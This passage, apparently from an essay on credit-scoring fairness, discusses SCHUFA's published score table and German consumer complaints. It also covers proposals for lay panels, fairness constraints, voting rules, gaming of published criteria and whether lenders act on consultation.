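With such a table, people can work out how many points a mistake takes off their score. If Ben lived in Germany and his file showed a stranger's default as recently settled, he would lose 164 points. The loss would shrink to 129 points a year after settlement and 112 after two years. If the file showed the debt as unpaid, he would have no score, because SCHUFA does not calculate one while a default is outstanding.

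Readers can also find oddities in the rule. Someone with no bank contract gets 18 points for that criterion because, SCHUFA explains, a person without an account cannot overdraw it. If she opens her first current account with an overdraft, she drops to zero, and a year later she has only 12 points. A young person therefore loses points for taking the first step towards a credit history. This may be justified if new account holders default more often, and publishing default rates beside the points would let people check.

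*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints made to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. It describes people whose scores fell when the scoring system changed, even though their finances had stayed the same. One had more than €300,000 available and no debts, and objected to a score of 695. Others said they had lost points for switching to a cheaper bank or phone company. A 22-year-old complained that the criteria treated ordinary features of being young as risks. The vzbv selected striking cases and cautions that they cannot show how common these problems are.

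Many of these people criticised the rule as well as their own scores. One asked what their home had to do with their finances. In the FCA's experiment, by contrast, showing people the decision rule made them less likely to notice faults in its logic. The difference may be that people who go to an advice centre already suspect something is wrong.

Young people's complaint about age is hard to settle. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not inputs (Biallo, 2026). But a 22-year-old is unlikely to have had a credit card for 15 years. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*, a consumer advice centre considers the complaint only partly justified, and regional banks also use other factors to assess their customers.

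Publication has not made the whole system visible. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that found SCHUFA also sells banks a separate mortgage score. Banks request it about 300 times a week, and some large customers can buy further data based on 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it never promised to offer only one score. The vzbv and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch object that consumers cannot follow these other assessments in the same way.

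Lenders have a good reason to use more than one model. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) points out that a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. It criticizes how SCHUFA handled the extra scores after advertising complete transparency. A lender could use several models and still publish a table for each.

The public table also matters only where companies use it. SCHUFA says about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched, and it has given the rest until the end of 2028. Even then, each lender will choose its own cut-off, so Ben could calculate his exact score and still not know whether it was high enough.

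### A seat in model review

Lenders usually have staff who review a new model before release, and they could include a representative of applicants in that review. Suppose the lender wants to lower Rule A's limit on debt payments from 40% of income to 35%, and its analysis shows that this would reduce losses from default. The representative asks how many rejected applicants the lender has advised to aim for 40%. Staff find 300, of whom 120 have already cut their debt payments to between 35% and 40% of income. The reviewers could then keep the old limit for those 120 people for a year.

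The German complaints suggest that such questions come up in practice. One person told an advice centre that their rating had risen under the old system and fallen sharply a day later under the new one. A reviewer with everyone's old and new scores could have counted such falls before the new system was released and asked SCHUFA to prepare an explanation for the people affected.

The representative would need figures on who gains and who loses, and might have to keep some of them confidential, but would not need to read the model's code. One vote among seven would rarely decide anything, so a right to delay release until the lender answers a question in writing would be more useful.

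### A combined procedure

These routes could be combined with feedback on decisions, so that each handles the questions it suits.

The lender would first write hard limits as rules that no rating can override. Some, such as bans on certain inputs, would come from the law. The panel could propose others, for example that more income must never lower a score, or that every rejected applicant must have a feasible way to qualify within two years. Rule B would fail the second requirement, because Ben would have to wait three years. Accepting paid rent as an alternative might fix that.

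Comparisons would then help with trade-offs that people find hard to settle with a general principle, such as how many years of credit history should make up for higher debts. The lender would show raters made-up pairs of applicants, including pairs like Eli and Fay, on whom Rules A and B disagree. It would use Jung's method to find a rule consistent with the raters' answers.

A limit on the gap between groups can go into the same calculation. If p_i is applicant i's chance of approval, the two kinds of requirement are

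p_i − p_j ≤ γ, for each judged pair

(average p in group 1) − (average p in group 2) ≤ δ

Here γ is the gap allowed within a pair and δ is the gap allowed between groups. A second group limit, with the groups swapped, limits the gap in the other direction. Both requirements involve only adding and subtracting chances of approval, so the software can penalise violations of either in the same way. Giving everyone the same chance would satisfy all the limits, so a solution always exists, though it may predict repayment badly.

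The savings example shows what the cost can be. Suppose raters want men and women with the same savings to have the same chance. Let h be the approval rate for people with savings and l the rate for people without. The gap between men and women is then

(0.6h + 0.4l) − (0.2h + 0.8l) = 0.4(h − l)

With approval rates of 80% and 30%, the gap is 20 points. To keep it within five points, the lender could let the two rates differ by at most 12.5 points, for example by approving 50% of people with savings and 40% of those without. Those rates would meet both requirements, but the lender would turn away many savers who would have repaid. Once the panel saw this effect, it might accept a larger gap or ask the lender to look for an input that predicts repayment and differs less between men and women.

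Before release, the lender would test the rule on its whole applicant population, including the people it had rejected. If raters had judged 500 pairs, they would have seen at most 1,000 of 10,000 applicants. The test would measure gaps between groups, check that every rejected applicant had a way to qualify, and count the decisions that differed from the old rule's. If the rule failed, the lender would return to the trade-offs.

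After release, the lender would monitor the same figures and record the cause of every successful appeal. Suppose Ben wins an appeal by producing records of foreign loans, and two other people do the same within three months. A standing commitment would require the review committee to consider changing the rule after three successful appeals with the same cause. If the committee decided to count foreign loans, the lender would rerun the applications of everyone it had rejected for a short credit history and invite them to send their records. Dev might then get a loan without appealing.

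Researchers have tested several of the parts, but how well they would work together in a real lender is an open question.

### Do lay people misread the metrics?

Some affected people probably misunderstand the fairness metrics. Eight of the 18 people in the EARN study found the program mentally demanding, and one called comparing metrics "mind-twisting". Another argued against group metrics because a lender might favour women simply to bring their approval rate closer to men's. That objection is reasonable for overall approval rates, but the team was discussing conditional parity, which compares people with similar savings or jobs. In Verheyden's study, too, few people understood the measures behind the display.

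Thresholds are easy to misjudge too. Luo and colleagues describe their participants' limits as stricter than law and common practice, which treat a ratio of 0.8 between approval rates as fair enough. Whether a limit on the gap between rates is stricter depends on how many people the lender approves. A gap of nine points gives a ratio of 0.85 when the rates are 60% and 51%, but a ratio of 0.70, which is below 0.8, when they are 30% and 21%.

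But some participants understood an important limit of a metric called equal opportunity. They rejected it because it covers only people whom the data label as good credit risks. Describing results as numbers of people may be the best remedy for misunderstanding, since six participants asked for clearer practical implications. For example, a lender could ask the panel whether it would accept 20 fewer approvals per 100 women than per 100 men, and check that members understood the question before counting their answers.

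### Could majorities overrule minorities?

The first EARN team agreed to drop minority preferences, and a larger vote could do the same without any discussion. Luo and colleagues calculated the result if each first choice counted for three points, each second choice for two and each third choice for one. Conditional parity would win with 36 points, ahead of the two individual metrics, consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Half the participants had put an individual metric first, but they would lose because they had split their support between two metrics that had 44 points together.

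Requiring unanimity protects minorities better, but it deadlocked the second team until its members combined their metrics. It also lets one person block a change that everyone else needs.

A randomly chosen panel may also include no one from a minority group. If recent immigrants make up 10% of applicants, a panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including none (0.9^12). The lender could reserve places for the people the rule affects most, and publish objections alongside the panel's decision. The hard limits protect minorities more strongly, because even a majority willing to penalise recent immigrants could not remove the immigrants' way to qualify.

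### Do published rules invite gaming?

People change their behaviour when they know the rule. SCHUFA counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, so someone who compares four phone contracts in one month may keep all 99 points, while someone who spreads the same inquiries over a year could get none. Other people may keep an old credit card they never use, though neither habit makes them more likely to repay.

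The German evidence suggests that this can harm consumers as well as lenders. Some people told advice centres that they felt forced to stay with their current providers to protect their scores. They might pay more for electricity or banking as a result.

Besides choosing inputs that are hard to fake, a lender can check each row of the table against later defaults. If 4% of people with 15-year-old cards defaulted before publication and 6% afterwards, the lender should assign fewer points to that row. SCHUFA's table has been public only since March 2026, so gaming has had little time to show up in defaults.

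### Does consultation change anything?

A lender can listen to affected people without changing its rule. No lender had agreed to adopt what the EARN teams chose. One person who disputed the new German score reported that SCHUFA had replied that the score was correct and could not be changed. The vzbv notes, however, that SCHUFA says it is working on the problem of contract switches. Inquiries also now count for about 20% of the score, compared with 40% in the old bank score, but SCHUFA attributes the lower weight to changes in how people shop.

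Legal pressure has a clearer effect. Since November 20, 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, as Schaaf reports in *Schufa* (2026). In October, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned rulings in four disputes about how fully SCHUFA must explain its scoring, and a court in Dresden must hear the cases again, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). These duties concern explanation, but SCHUFA can still choose most of its criteria.

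A lender could show that a consultation was more than a formality by saying in advance which parts of the rule were open to change and answering each recommendation in writing. It could then publish how many decisions the new rule had changed. A count of zero might mean that the panel had approved of the existing rule, but if the panel had asked for changes, applicants would know that the lender had ignored its requests.
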